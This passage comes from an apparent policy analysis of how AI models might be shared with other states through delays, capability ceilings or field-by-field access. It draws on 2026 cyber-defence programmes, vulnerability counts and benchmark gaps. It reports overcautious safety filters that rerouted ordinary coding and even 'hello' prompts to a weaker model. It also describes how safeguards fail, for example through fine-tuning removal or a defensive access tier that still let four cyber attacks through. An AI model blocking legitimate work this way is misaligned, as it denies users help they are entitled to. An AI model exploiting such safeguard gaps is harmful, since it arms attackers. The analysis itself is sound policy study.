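A delay is therefore easiest to justify for cyber capabilities, where defenders can use the time for specific work. The releases of 2026 give some evidence of how much of that work they complete.

### The head starts of 2026

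On April 7, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could secure important software. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and about 50 organisations had access in all. Within weeks, the White House blocked a plan to expand the group to 120, citing national security and the availability of computing power, according to ORF Middle East.

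On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. The company expected many other developers to have models of this class within six to twelve months, which was in effect a forecast of how long the buffer would last. It warned that those developers might release their models without safeguards against misuse.

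The programme grew again in the autumn. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic merged Glasswing into a broader scheme for vetted security professionals. Smaller security firms, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws could now apply. Most of them had waited six months longer than the first partners.

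OpenAI's head start was much shorter. On June 26 it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. It released the model to the public 13 days later. If a partner had found a serious software flaw on the first day and the maintainers had taken the average two weeks to patch it, the patch would have arrived just after the public release, leaving users no time to install it beforehand. OpenAI did not name the partners, so outsiders cannot easily trace what they fixed.

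Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an order that let developers voluntarily offer models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners received them. A full 30 days plus another 13 would be about six weeks, which is still shorter than the two months needed for an average patch and the usual installation period.

### What defenders fixed

Some Glasswing partners quickly used their time to find vulnerabilities. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older model. By late May, the partners together had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

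Later totals are larger but harder to interpret. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that organisations had released over 9,300 patches, a count based on data from only 33 of them. If each patch fixed one flaw, about 7% of the flaws had been fixed, but the true share could be higher because one patch can fix several. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports Anthropic's own estimate that the programme's full impact will be at least five times larger than the survey shows.

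Open-source software gives a more detailed record, because Anthropic publishes a running count. On November 2, nearly seven months after the launch, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard showed these totals for all its Claude models:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
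| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. This figure should rise because many of the reports were recent, but users may not have installed the patches already released. Roughly 28,000 candidate flaws had not gone to an outside firm or directly to a maintainer. Checking them would take more than two years at the average pace of review since April.

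*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, gives a harsher account. He counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, with just 15 added since September. That probably understates the progress, because Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches in September, when Garrity examined the same records for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and 208 more by November. Anthropic's two sets of records don't agree, and a supplier would need better records to show a recipient what a delay had achieved.

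Garrity also found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers as of September, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. Maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. By November, he knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that he attributed to Anthropic. This could mean that most of the flaws were never very dangerous, or that attackers did not yet have models good enough to exploit them, which is what the restricted release was meant to achieve.

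The repairs were slow mainly because too few people were available to do them. Anthropic found that checking, reporting and patching had become the bottleneck, and some volunteer maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies that fixed their own code moved faster, using one of Anthropic's public models to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. A supplier that wants its delay to improve safety may therefore achieve more by paying for reviewers and maintainers than by making the delay months longer.

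### How soon open-weight models catch up

Open-weight models put an upper limit on any useful delay. They trailed the frontier by about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks into a single score for general capability. On cyber tasks, the UK's AISI estimated that two leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind.

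The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, evaluated the open-weight Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI ran the models on nine benchmarks in five domains and estimated each model's overall capability from the tasks it solved. DeepSeek V4 scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was comparable to American models only about two months old. CAISI attributes the difference to the choice of tests, since DeepSeek V4 did worse on some that DeepSeek had not reported, including one that CAISI had built and kept private.

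These estimates suggest that withholding a model for more than about four to eight months adds little safety. By then, someone in the recipient state who wants to misuse AI can download a model of similar ability, which may be harder to control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can cheaply remove an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further. So a very long delay could push users towards models that nobody supervises.

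The guarantee also loses its value to the recipient at about the same point, unless the recipient distrusts Chinese models or lacks the computers to run them. The useful delay would lengthen if Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their weights and shorten if they caught up faster. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch estimate of five to 22 months, depending on the task.

An average lag can mislead a supplier that wants to choose a single interval for every use. CAISI's results for individual domains show why:

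| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Expert scientific reasoning (FrontierScience) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |

In science, DeepSeek V4 roughly matched Opus 4.6, an American model about two months older, but it was well behind in hacking. An eight-month delay could therefore withhold scientific help long after an open-weight model offers it. In hacking, the same delay might end before any open-weight model has caught up, so a longer delay would still have some effect. However, these benchmarks test only a small part of what models can do, and none measures help with a biological weapon. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the tasks, and scores near 100% leave little room to show differences between models. AISI found a shorter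 lag on cyber tasks, which suggests that the gap there depends on which tasks and models the testers choose.

The effect of a fixed delay also depends on when it starts. CAISI compared publicly released models, so its results best fit a delay counted from general release. The comparison did not include Mythos Preview. An open-weight model could be eight months behind the best public model and considerably further behind the best model that a company has shared only with partners.

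### Defenders in the recipient state

A delay also keeps new models from people who would use them for defence. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* (2026), Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official, argues that AI can shift the balance in favour of defenders, but only if as many of them as possible can use it, even if some attackers also get access. He compares this to open-source software and to programmes that pay outsiders to find flaws, both of which expose weaknesses but improve security overall. He expects adversaries to obtain strong models anyway, by getting around safeguards, gaining illicit access or building their own. Ferren cites estimates that China is three to eight months behind, and wants the United States to use that time to repair as much software as it can.

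His main concern is American networks, but the argument is stronger for a recipient state, whose defenders would start later. Suppose the delay is six months, attackers get an equivalent model after four, and defenders need three months to find and fix the flaws in their systems. Defenders in the supplier state finish a month before attackers get the model. Because of the delay, defenders in the recipient state start two months after attackers get theirs and finish in month nine, so they are exposed for five months.

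Governments outside Glasswing saw this problem in 2026. Germany's central bank publicly called for European access to Mythos, and India's finance minister held an emergency meeting with the central bank and the national cyber response team. A Singaporean minister told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos and should not count on early access to every frontier model. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned that most governments and central banks could become dependent on American companies for cybersecurity, but acknowledged that experts disagree about the scale of the threat.

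Supporters of a delay can reply that, as under a ceiling, the recipient benefits from repairs to widely used software, such as Mozilla's fixes to Firefox. Anthropic's published findings include a serious flaw in DHIS2, an open-source health-data system that many health ministries in poorer countries use. The recipient's defenders would also have some means of defence during the delay, since Anthropic notes that many generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws. Toner accepts that frontier models also help, to some extent and in some cases, against attacks by older ones.

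Ferren's case is weaker in one respect, because defenders with early access found far more flaws than they could fix, and giving the model to more of them will not help much where nobody has time to write patches. But that shortage of time mostly affects volunteers who maintain software for others. A bank or tax authority that runs its own code is closer to the companies that patched quickly, and no one abroad is likely to fix that code for it. The better reply to Ferren is to let such organisations in the recipient state use the model for defence from the start, with vetting like Glasswing's, and to apply the delay only to everyone else.

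## How access can differ by domain

Under domain-differentiated access, a recipient's access depends on what the model will be used for, across the whole agreement. A time delay already works this way in part if a bank's security team gets a new model at once while everyone else waits six months. To give a recipient full help with medicine and almost none with hacking or weapons, the supplier has to separate those abilities, either inside the model or by controlling who uses it and for what.

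### Four ways to share health capability

The simplest option is a narrow model built for one field. Basecamp Research (2026), a biotechnology company, offers two kinds under the name EDEN, one that designs antibiotics and one that picks out the proteins in a pathogen most likely to provoke a protective immune response. Because a model like this can't break into a network, the supplier doesn't have to trust the recipient with cyber capabilities. It still has to trust the recipient with biological ones, since a tool that designs useful molecules might also help design harmful ones. A narrow model also can't do general tasks such as summarising a clinical trial, and it may need a general model to operate it. Basecamp Research made EDEN available through Claude, which turns a scientist's plain-language request into a series of steps, so a supplier that wants to share only EDEN would have to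 find another way to run it.

A developer can instead remove dangerous material, such as papers on how to make a pathogen more harmful, from a general model's training data. The model can still write software, translate and discuss most of medicine, but it hasn't learned the removed material, so users can't extract it with a clever request. The developer has to trust that it found the dangerous documents and that users won't supply the missing material themselves.

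The supplier can also leave the model's capabilities intact and put filters around it. Anthropic's filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers and stop the main model from responding. The supplier then has to rely on the filters, which sometimes fail. The recipient has to trust the supplier to apply only the filters they agreed on. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised for its handling of limits on AI-development questions and decided to make those limits visible.

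The last method is to lift the filters for vetted users, who then get the model's full ability in their field. The supplier relies on its checks of who these users are, what they do and how well they protect their accounts. The recipient has to trust the supplier to vet its people fairly.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 was released only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. If Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 cannot reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests.

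Anthropic can lift these restrictions one field at a time. The cyber defenders got the model without its cyber safeguards, while the company planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep the cyber ones. An agreement between states could likewise set restrictions separately for each field and each group of users.

The settings make a large difference to what users can do. Anthropic tested a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, on ten challenges that each required a multi-stage cyber operation, with five attempts at each, and Help Net Security reported the results. For an ordinary user, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. For a user with Defense Access, a tier meant for investigating incidents and analysing flaws, they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. For a user with Red Team Access, which also covers authorised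 simulated attacks, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The safeguards alone therefore cut the model's success rate from 68% to zero, although the four successes show that the boundary around the defensive tier isn't exact.

This protection hindered legitimate users. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes an immediate backlash from AI researchers over the rerouted questions. A common complaint was that Fable 5 turned away cyber questions in general, including ordinary programming. Developers reported that it handed over to Opus when they asked it to scan code for unused lines, and that common programming terms such as "unsafe" and "hook" could set off the filter. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report from Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at the Gates Foundation, who found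 that Fable switched to Opus at the start of nearly every session, even when he had typed only "hello!".

Anthropic had intended a narrower block. It sorts cyber requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), low-risk work such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, and benign work such as debugging. It aims to block the first two and allow the last. It also blocks many low-risk requests as a safety margin, because some attacks are disguised as harmless requests. The complaint therefore misstates the policy, though it fairly describes what many users experienced. That description probably became more accurate in the following weeks, because Anthropic relaunched Fable after the June export-control order with a new classifier that interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often.

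Domain restrictions affect some users much more than others. Anthropic's early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that is an average over all users. Fallbacks are concentrated among people who work in the restricted fields, so a virologist may see one in nearly every session.

The next version, which Anthropic also offers under two names, gives another rough measure. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 scores 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of general coding, and Fable 5.1 scores 55.8% with its safeguards on. The two are the same model, so the safeguards probably explain most of this noticeable five-point loss, although some of it could be chance.

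The filters have become more precise. By August, an update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, and Fable 5.1 reduced cyber interventions in the company's coding tool by around 60% per session. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company started with such broad filters because waiting for better ones would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. A supplier state would face the same choice for each release between delivering early with crude filters that hurt users in the restricted fields and making everyone wait for more precise ones.

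### Whether the abilities come apart

Filters and vetting restrict what people can do with a model that has every ability. A supplier might prefer to export a model without the dangerous abilities, but there is good evidence that this would be difficult, at least for cyber. Anthropic did not set out to train Mythos Preview to hack, and it attributes the model's hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work alone. If that is right, a supplier could not remove the skill by leaving out training in hacking.

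A model that does well on one standard test of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding usually does well on the others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compared dozens of public models on such tests. They found that a single common factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three factors for about 97%.

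Skill in biology also seems to rise with general ability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* describes a benchmark of 99 questions based on real, messy biological data. On the 76 that at least one human expert had solved, Mythos Preview scored 82.6% and the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 36.8%. In a more specialised test, Anthropic asked several models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. Its Mythos-class models beat dedicated protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. A supplier that withheld only specialised biology tools might therefore still export much of their capability through general models.

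But the scores rise together because developers usually try to make their models better at everything. The correlation therefore doesn't show what would happen if a developer deliberately tried to hold one ability down. Models can also have uneven abilities without any such effort, as DeepSeek V4 Pro does in science and hacking.

The better evidence comes from experiments that deliberately remove training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text about dangerous biology removed. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, which a classifier could then check more closely. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training. The models trained on filtered data showed much less knowledge of the dangerous material, and the researchers saw no loss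 in unrelated abilities.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats. The models resisted this more than ten times better than models protected by existing methods applied after training. However, the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, and a model connected to a search engine could find much of that information itself.

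Later results on how cleanly filtering removes dangerous knowledge are mixed. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. The filter therefore removed only about a third of what the models knew beyond chance, and they knew little to begin with. Performance on harmless tasks did not fall significantly.

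Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, got a stronger result by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping other abilities. In their largest models, the filtering reduced medical ability as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000, and it worked better as the models grew. This is encouraging for separability because medicine overlaps with subjects the researchers wanted to keep, but even their largest models were far smaller than frontier models.

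All three experiments removed knowledge, and none tried to remove hacking skill from a strong coding model. I expect that would be much harder, because reading unfamiliar code and working out why it fails takes most of the skills needed to find a security flaw. Filtering also requires the supplier to train a separate model for recipients, unless it is willing to sell the filtered one at home. With classifiers, it can train one model and change the settings. Data filtering therefore looks most useful as an extra layer of protection against biological weapons, and much less useful for exporting a strong coding model that cannot hack.

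### Where to draw the line in code and in biology

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders both start by finding a flaw, which defenders then patch and attackers exploit. Fable 5.1's filters follow this division. Users may look for flaws in source code, but the model passes requests to develop exploits or test a network's defences to an Opus model. The division is imperfect because an attacker can sometimes build an exploit from a public description of a flaw or from its patch. Anthropic accepts this for flaws that other widely available models can find, reasoning that defenders gain more than attackers from knowing about them, but it tries to block searches for flaws that only its own model could find.

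That boundary moves as other models improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that revealed the flaw before anyone else knew about it would have helped attackers greatly, but revealing it today adds nothing because every scanner already detects it. An agreement that used this test would gradually widen cyber access without renegotiation.

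A supplier can also use a restricted model to repair a customer's code without giving the customer open-ended access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a product that uses the restricted model to scan code for flaws and suggest patches. This gives the customer much less freedom to direct the model towards an attack. A recipient state's tax authority could use such a service if it were willing to let a foreign company's model read its code.

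Legitimate and dangerous work are harder to separate in biology. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Legitimate work in both cases involves handling dangerous material, and a request for help with that step may look the same whoever sends it.

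Anthropic distinguishes between everyday health questions and professional research. Since the August update, Fable 5 has been able to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms and support doctors with more of their clinical work. It still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes it unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. A promise of "full access for health" could therefore cover only everyday and clinical uses, or it could include research as well. A supplier can help clinics with fairly little risk, but vaccine laboratories need some of the knowledge it wants to withhold.

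### A health ministry asks for help with a vaccine

Suppose a new respiratory virus is spreading in a recipient state. The health ministry wants to choose a viral protein for a vaccine to target, plan laboratory work with the live virus, explain trial results to clinics, and check its vaccination register for security flaws. The table shows roughly what help the ministry could get under each method, assuming filters like those on Fable 5.1 and vetting that covers only life sciences.

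| Request | Narrow vaccine model | General model with filtered data | Complete model behind filters | Vetted access for biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a protein to target | Yes | Partly, depending on what the developer removed | From a weaker model | Yes |
| Plan work with the live virus | No | Poorly, unless the ministry supplies the information | From a weaker model, if at all | Probably, if the vetting covers it |
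| Explain trial results to clinics | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Find flaws in the register's source code | No | Yes | Yes, but without exploits | Yes, but without exploits |

The narrow model would help most at the start. Basecamp Research claims in a press release that its vaccine tool, used through Claude, can reduce several weeks of research on a pathogen to a single conversation. Choosing a target is only an early step, and the ministry would need other tools or more people for almost everything that follows.

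If a model is trained on filtered data, its usefulness depends on how much the developer removed. If the developer removed only detailed instructions for making pathogens more dangerous, the model might still be a good assistant for vaccine research. If it removed most of virology to be safe, the ministry would have to supply the relevant papers with each request. *Deep Ignorance* suggests this could work, but it would work equally well for someone planning an attack, so the supplier would probably want filters as well.

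With Fable-type filters, the ministry would get the best model for its clinics and an older or smaller fallback model for its laboratory. The capability gap and the value of the guarantee would therefore differ by field. In virology, where the ministry most needs the guarantee, its only benefit would be the fallback model's advantage over the best model the ministry could download for free.

Vetted access comes closest to meeting the request. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved professionals use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research and development, while the model's other restrictions stay in place. But when Mythos 5.1 launched, only a set of US organisations could use it. Anthropic was working with the US government to add more domestic and international partners, so a ministry abroad would have had to wait for both the company and the government to agree.

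An access guarantee would have to make this kind of admission a right, with published criteria and a deadline for each decision. The cyber programme is a partial model. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days, while reviews for Red Team Access may take a few weeks, and qualifying organisations can use the lower tier while they wait. The company and the US government together review each applicant for the most permissive tier, which covers tests on systems such as power grids and government networks. A few weeks is a long time in an epidemic, so the ministry would do better to have its laboratories approved in advance.

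Vetting is also harder when the user is a state. A company can check that a laboratory exists, employs qualified virologists and has a plausible reason to study a pathogen, but it can't easily check whether the government will later move those virologists to a weapons programme. In its August explanation of the biology safeguards, Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. The supplier can monitor how the laboratory uses the model, which requires keeping records of its requests. Anthropic's planned system for business customers would store such records on infrastructure that the customer controls and, by default, leave any human review to the customer. That may reassure a company worried about its trade secrets, but a supplier that suspects the government would be unlikely to accept it as the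 reviewer.

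## How predictable each rule is, tested on the releases of 2025 and 2026

A health ministry that plans its laboratories and clinics around a foreign model needs to know roughly how good that model will be next year and how far it will lag behind the models other countries have. The release dates of 2025 and 2026 show which models a recipient would have had under each rule if an agreement had been in force.

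### When a delay is stricter than a ceiling

Write *c(t)* for the capability of the best model on general release in the supplier state at time *t*. Let *k* be the ceiling, *D* the delay, and *t*\* the crossing date, on which a generally released model first exceeds *k*. At time *T*, the best model that the recipient may use has capability

- min(*c(T)*, *k*) under a ceiling
- *c(T − D)* under a delay.

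Suppose that capability only rises, and that models first exceed the ceiling *k* at *t*\*. Before *t*\*, the ceiling withholds nothing, while the delay withholds everything released in the last *D* months. Between *t*\* and *t*\* + *D*, the ceiling limits the recipient to capability *k*. The delay is at least as strict in this period because it delivers only models released before *t*\*, none of which exceeds *k*. From *t*\* + *D* onwards, the delay delivers models that the ceiling would withhold permanently.

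The delay is therefore the stricter rule until *t*\* + *D*, and the ceiling is stricter afterwards, however fast capability grows. If capability grows at a steady rate *r*, the capability gap under a delay is always *rD*. Under a ceiling, the gap is zero until the crossing date *t*\*. After that it is *r*(*T* − *t*\*), which reaches *rD* at *t*\* + *D* and keeps growing without limit.

The weakest assumption is that danger and general capability rise together. A ceiling limits danger, so treating *k* as a point on a scale of general capability only works if every model more capable than the first dangerous one is dangerous too. If a company built a better general model that stayed below the threshold, perhaps by filtering its training data, the recipient could get that model under the ceiling, and its level would rise again after *t*\*. The domains also reach their thresholds at different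 times; OpenAI's models reached High in biology more than six months before they did in cyber.

The capability of the best available model can also fall temporarily, as it did when Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The best remaining model scored less than a point lower on Epoch AI's index, so the drop makes little difference to the comparison between the rules.

### What a recipient would have had on October 1, 2026

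Epoch AI lists the models that set a new record on its Capabilities Index (ECI) when they came out. The table uses the scores Epoch published from data dated September 1, 2026, plus two later figures, 167 for GPT-6 Astra and about 165 for the best other model available on October 1. The crossing dates are when OpenAI first applied each rating to a released model: July 17, 2025 for High in biology (ChatGPT Agent), February 5, 2026 for High in cyber (GPT-5.3-Codex), and early September 2026 for Critical in cyber (Astra).

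| Rule | Best model for the recipient | Released | ECI | Gap to Astra, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-month delay | GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | 158.6 | 8 |
| 12-month delay | GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 | 17 |
| Ceiling at High, biology | o3-pro | June 10, 2025 | 147.5 | 19 |
| Ceiling at High, cyber | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 155.1 | 12 |
| Ceiling at Critical, cyber | Best model other than Astra | By October 1, 2026 | about 165 | about 2 |

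The order agrees with the *t*\* + *D* result. The ceiling became stricter than the six-month delay on August 5, 2026, six months after the High cyber crossing. It does not become stricter than the 12-month delay until February 5, 2027, so in October the 12-month delay was still the stricter rule.

Because records arrive in steps, the 12-month delay gives the recipient a model almost 14 months old. The next record-holder, GPT-5 Pro, came out on October 7, 2025, and so missed the cutoff by six days. (It would have added only 0.3 points.)

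Several of these offers score lower than a model anyone could download. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model from July 2026, scored 157.3, higher than the models offered under the 12-month delay and under both ceilings at High.

### How far to trust the figures

The scores are uncertain, and they change over time. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 Pro a 90% interval of 153.0 to 157.2, which overlaps with the intervals of the two record-holders that followed it. Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks and models. In its June edition, GPT-5.2 Pro had 154.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro 157.9. These shifts hardly affect the table, but they would matter a great deal to a treaty that set its ceiling as an ECI score. If the ceiling were 155, GPT-5.2 Pro would have moved from below it in June to above it in September, and Claude Opus 4.6 would have moved from above it (155.6) to just below it (154.98),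 even though neither model had changed.

A bigger problem is that OpenAI rates only its own models, so placing other developers' models on its scale is an assumption. The assumption matters fairly little for the High rating in cyber. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* places GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding version with stronger cyber skills, below High, so GPT-5.2 Pro probably belongs there too. Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex and scored within half a point of GPT-5.2 Pro in the September edition, so clearing it would barely change the result.

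The assumption matters more for the Critical threshold. Claude Fable 5 shares its underlying model with the restricted Mythos 5. If OpenAI's threshold also covered Fable 5 and every more capable model, the ceiling would be GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.7, and the gap would be about five points instead of two.

The crossing dates also depend partly on judgement. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex reached High when it released the model, but applied the rating as a precaution. If it had first applied the rating to GPT-5.4 Pro a month later, the recipient could have received GPT-5.3-Codex, and the ceiling would have been about one point higher for as long as it lasted.

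### How the gaps grow

The next table shows the same five rules over time. The October 2027 figures assume that the frontier rises from Astra's score by 14 points a year, Epoch AI's estimate of its pace since September 2024. This would put the frontier at 181.

| Gap in ECI points | Oct 2025 | Jan 2026 | Apr 2026 | Jul 2026 | Oct 2026 | Oct 2027 (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-month delay | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
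| 12-month delay | 13 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Ceiling at High, biology | 2 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 19 | 33 |
| Ceiling at High, cyber | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 26 |
| Ceiling at Critical, cyber | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16 |

On July 1, 2026, the biology ceiling and the 12-month delay both left the recipient with o3-pro. The date *t*\* + *D* came sixteen days later, and in August the recipient got GPT-5 under the delay, which the ceiling would have withheld permanently. The High cyber ceiling and the six-month delay also gave the same result that July, just before the delay became the more permissive rule there too.

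By October 2027, the gap under every ceiling has widened by 14 points. The gap under the 12-month delay is about 14 points, because the recipient got Astra in September 2027. The ceiling at Critical, which looked by far the least restrictive rule in 2026, now withholds slightly more than the 12-month delay.

The projection is rough because it runs to October 2027, nine months past the end of Epoch's own extrapolation, which gives a score of about 170 on January 1, 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. If progress slowed to eight points a year, the frontier would reach 175 by October 2027, the gap under a 12-month delay would shrink to eight points, and the gap under the High cyber ceiling would still grow to 20. Slower progress therefore reduces the recipient's gap under a delay, but under a ceiling it only makes the gap grow more slowly. The projection's starting point is also out of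 date, since Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* marks that model as deprecated and recommends the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

### A delay sets the months, not the gap

The amount of capability that a 12-month delay withholds from a recipient depends on how fast the frontier advances. According to Epoch AI, the frontier rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A 12-month delay signed before that change would eventually have withheld nearly twice as much capability under the same terms.

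Progress is more erratic over shorter periods. The four-month lag of open-weight models, for example, amounted to an average of eight points in Epoch AI's data since January 2026. At 14 points a year, it would be less than five. Several strong models came out close together that winter and spring, so each month of lag meant a larger gap in points than usual.

Points on an index are also hard to interpret. Another way to convert months into capability is to use METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. If that length doubles every *m* months, a delay of *D* months means that the supplier's best model can handle tasks 2^(*D/m*) times as long as the recipient's can. With a doubling time of four months:

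- a 6-month delay means tasks about 2.8 times as long (2^1.5)
- a 12-month delay means tasks 8 times as long (2^3).

If the time horizon doubles every four months, a 12-month delay leaves the recipient's model behind by a factor of eight, so when it can manage a two-hour task, the supplier's can manage a 16-hour one. This factor is sensitive to the doubling time. Epoch AI reports that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. If the four-month doubling time reflects that acceleration, the earlier one was 5.6 months, and a 12-month delay would have meant a factor of about 4.4.

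A ministry can't tell from either measure whether the older model is good enough for its own work. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve that converts an ECI score into an expected result. Where the curve is steep, a few points separate models that mostly fail from models that mostly succeed, but a gap of 14 points makes almost no difference on a benchmark that every recent model has mastered. A recipient that mainly wants translation may hardly notice a year's delay, while one that wants software agents to work unattended for a day may find that the delayed model can't do the job.

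The two states could instead agree on a fixed gap, with the supplier delivering any model once it is, say, ten points behind the frontier. The recipient would then know how far behind it was but not when the next model would arrive. Epoch's revisions to its scores would also move delivery dates. Fable 5's score rose by 1.5 points between the June and September editions, which is equal to more than a month of frontier progress at the current rate.

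### What each side can foresee under a ceiling

Until the crossing date, the recipient gets each new model at once, so it faces the same uncertainty as any customer in the supplier state. After that date, it can predict its access almost exactly because its best model stays the same, which suits a hospital that wants stable software. The recipient can't foresee the crossing date itself, and the supplier may not be able to either.

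OpenAI's warnings of an approaching threshold can be vague. In November 2025, the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rated the model below High in cyber, but OpenAI expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future", without giving a date. The next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was still below High. Its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High (*GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, 2026). A recipient following these system cards would have known that the ceiling was close, but not which release would be the last it received.

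The next threshold came with less notice. OpenAI published its warning about Astra on August 7, the day after reaching that conclusion based on evaluations from the previous few days. It released the model 27 days later, which leaves a ministry little time to prepare for a permanent halt in upgrades.

Forecasting from the trend helps only a little. Suppose both sides knew that the dangerous capability would appear at an ECI of 165. Epoch's trend line reaches that score in late August 2026, which was a good forecast, since the highest score on the September 1 list was 162.5 and Astra scored 167 two days later. But the upper edge of Epoch's 90% band reaches 165 at the end of April and the lower edge at the end of November, a window of about seven months. The real uncertainty is larger, because nobody knows in advance which score will correspond to a given danger.

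### What each side can foresee under a delay

Under a delay rule, the recipient knows in advance which models it will receive and when. On October 1, 2026, a state with a 12-month delay could have listed the record-setting models it would receive over the next year, starting with GPT-5 Pro on October 7, Gemini 3 Pro on November 18 and GPT-5.2 Pro on December 11, and ending with Astra in early September 2027. It could have tested its plans against the published benchmark results for each model. No model on Epoch's September list set a record after June 9, 2026, so the state could also expect no new record-setting model between June 9, 2027 and the start of that September.

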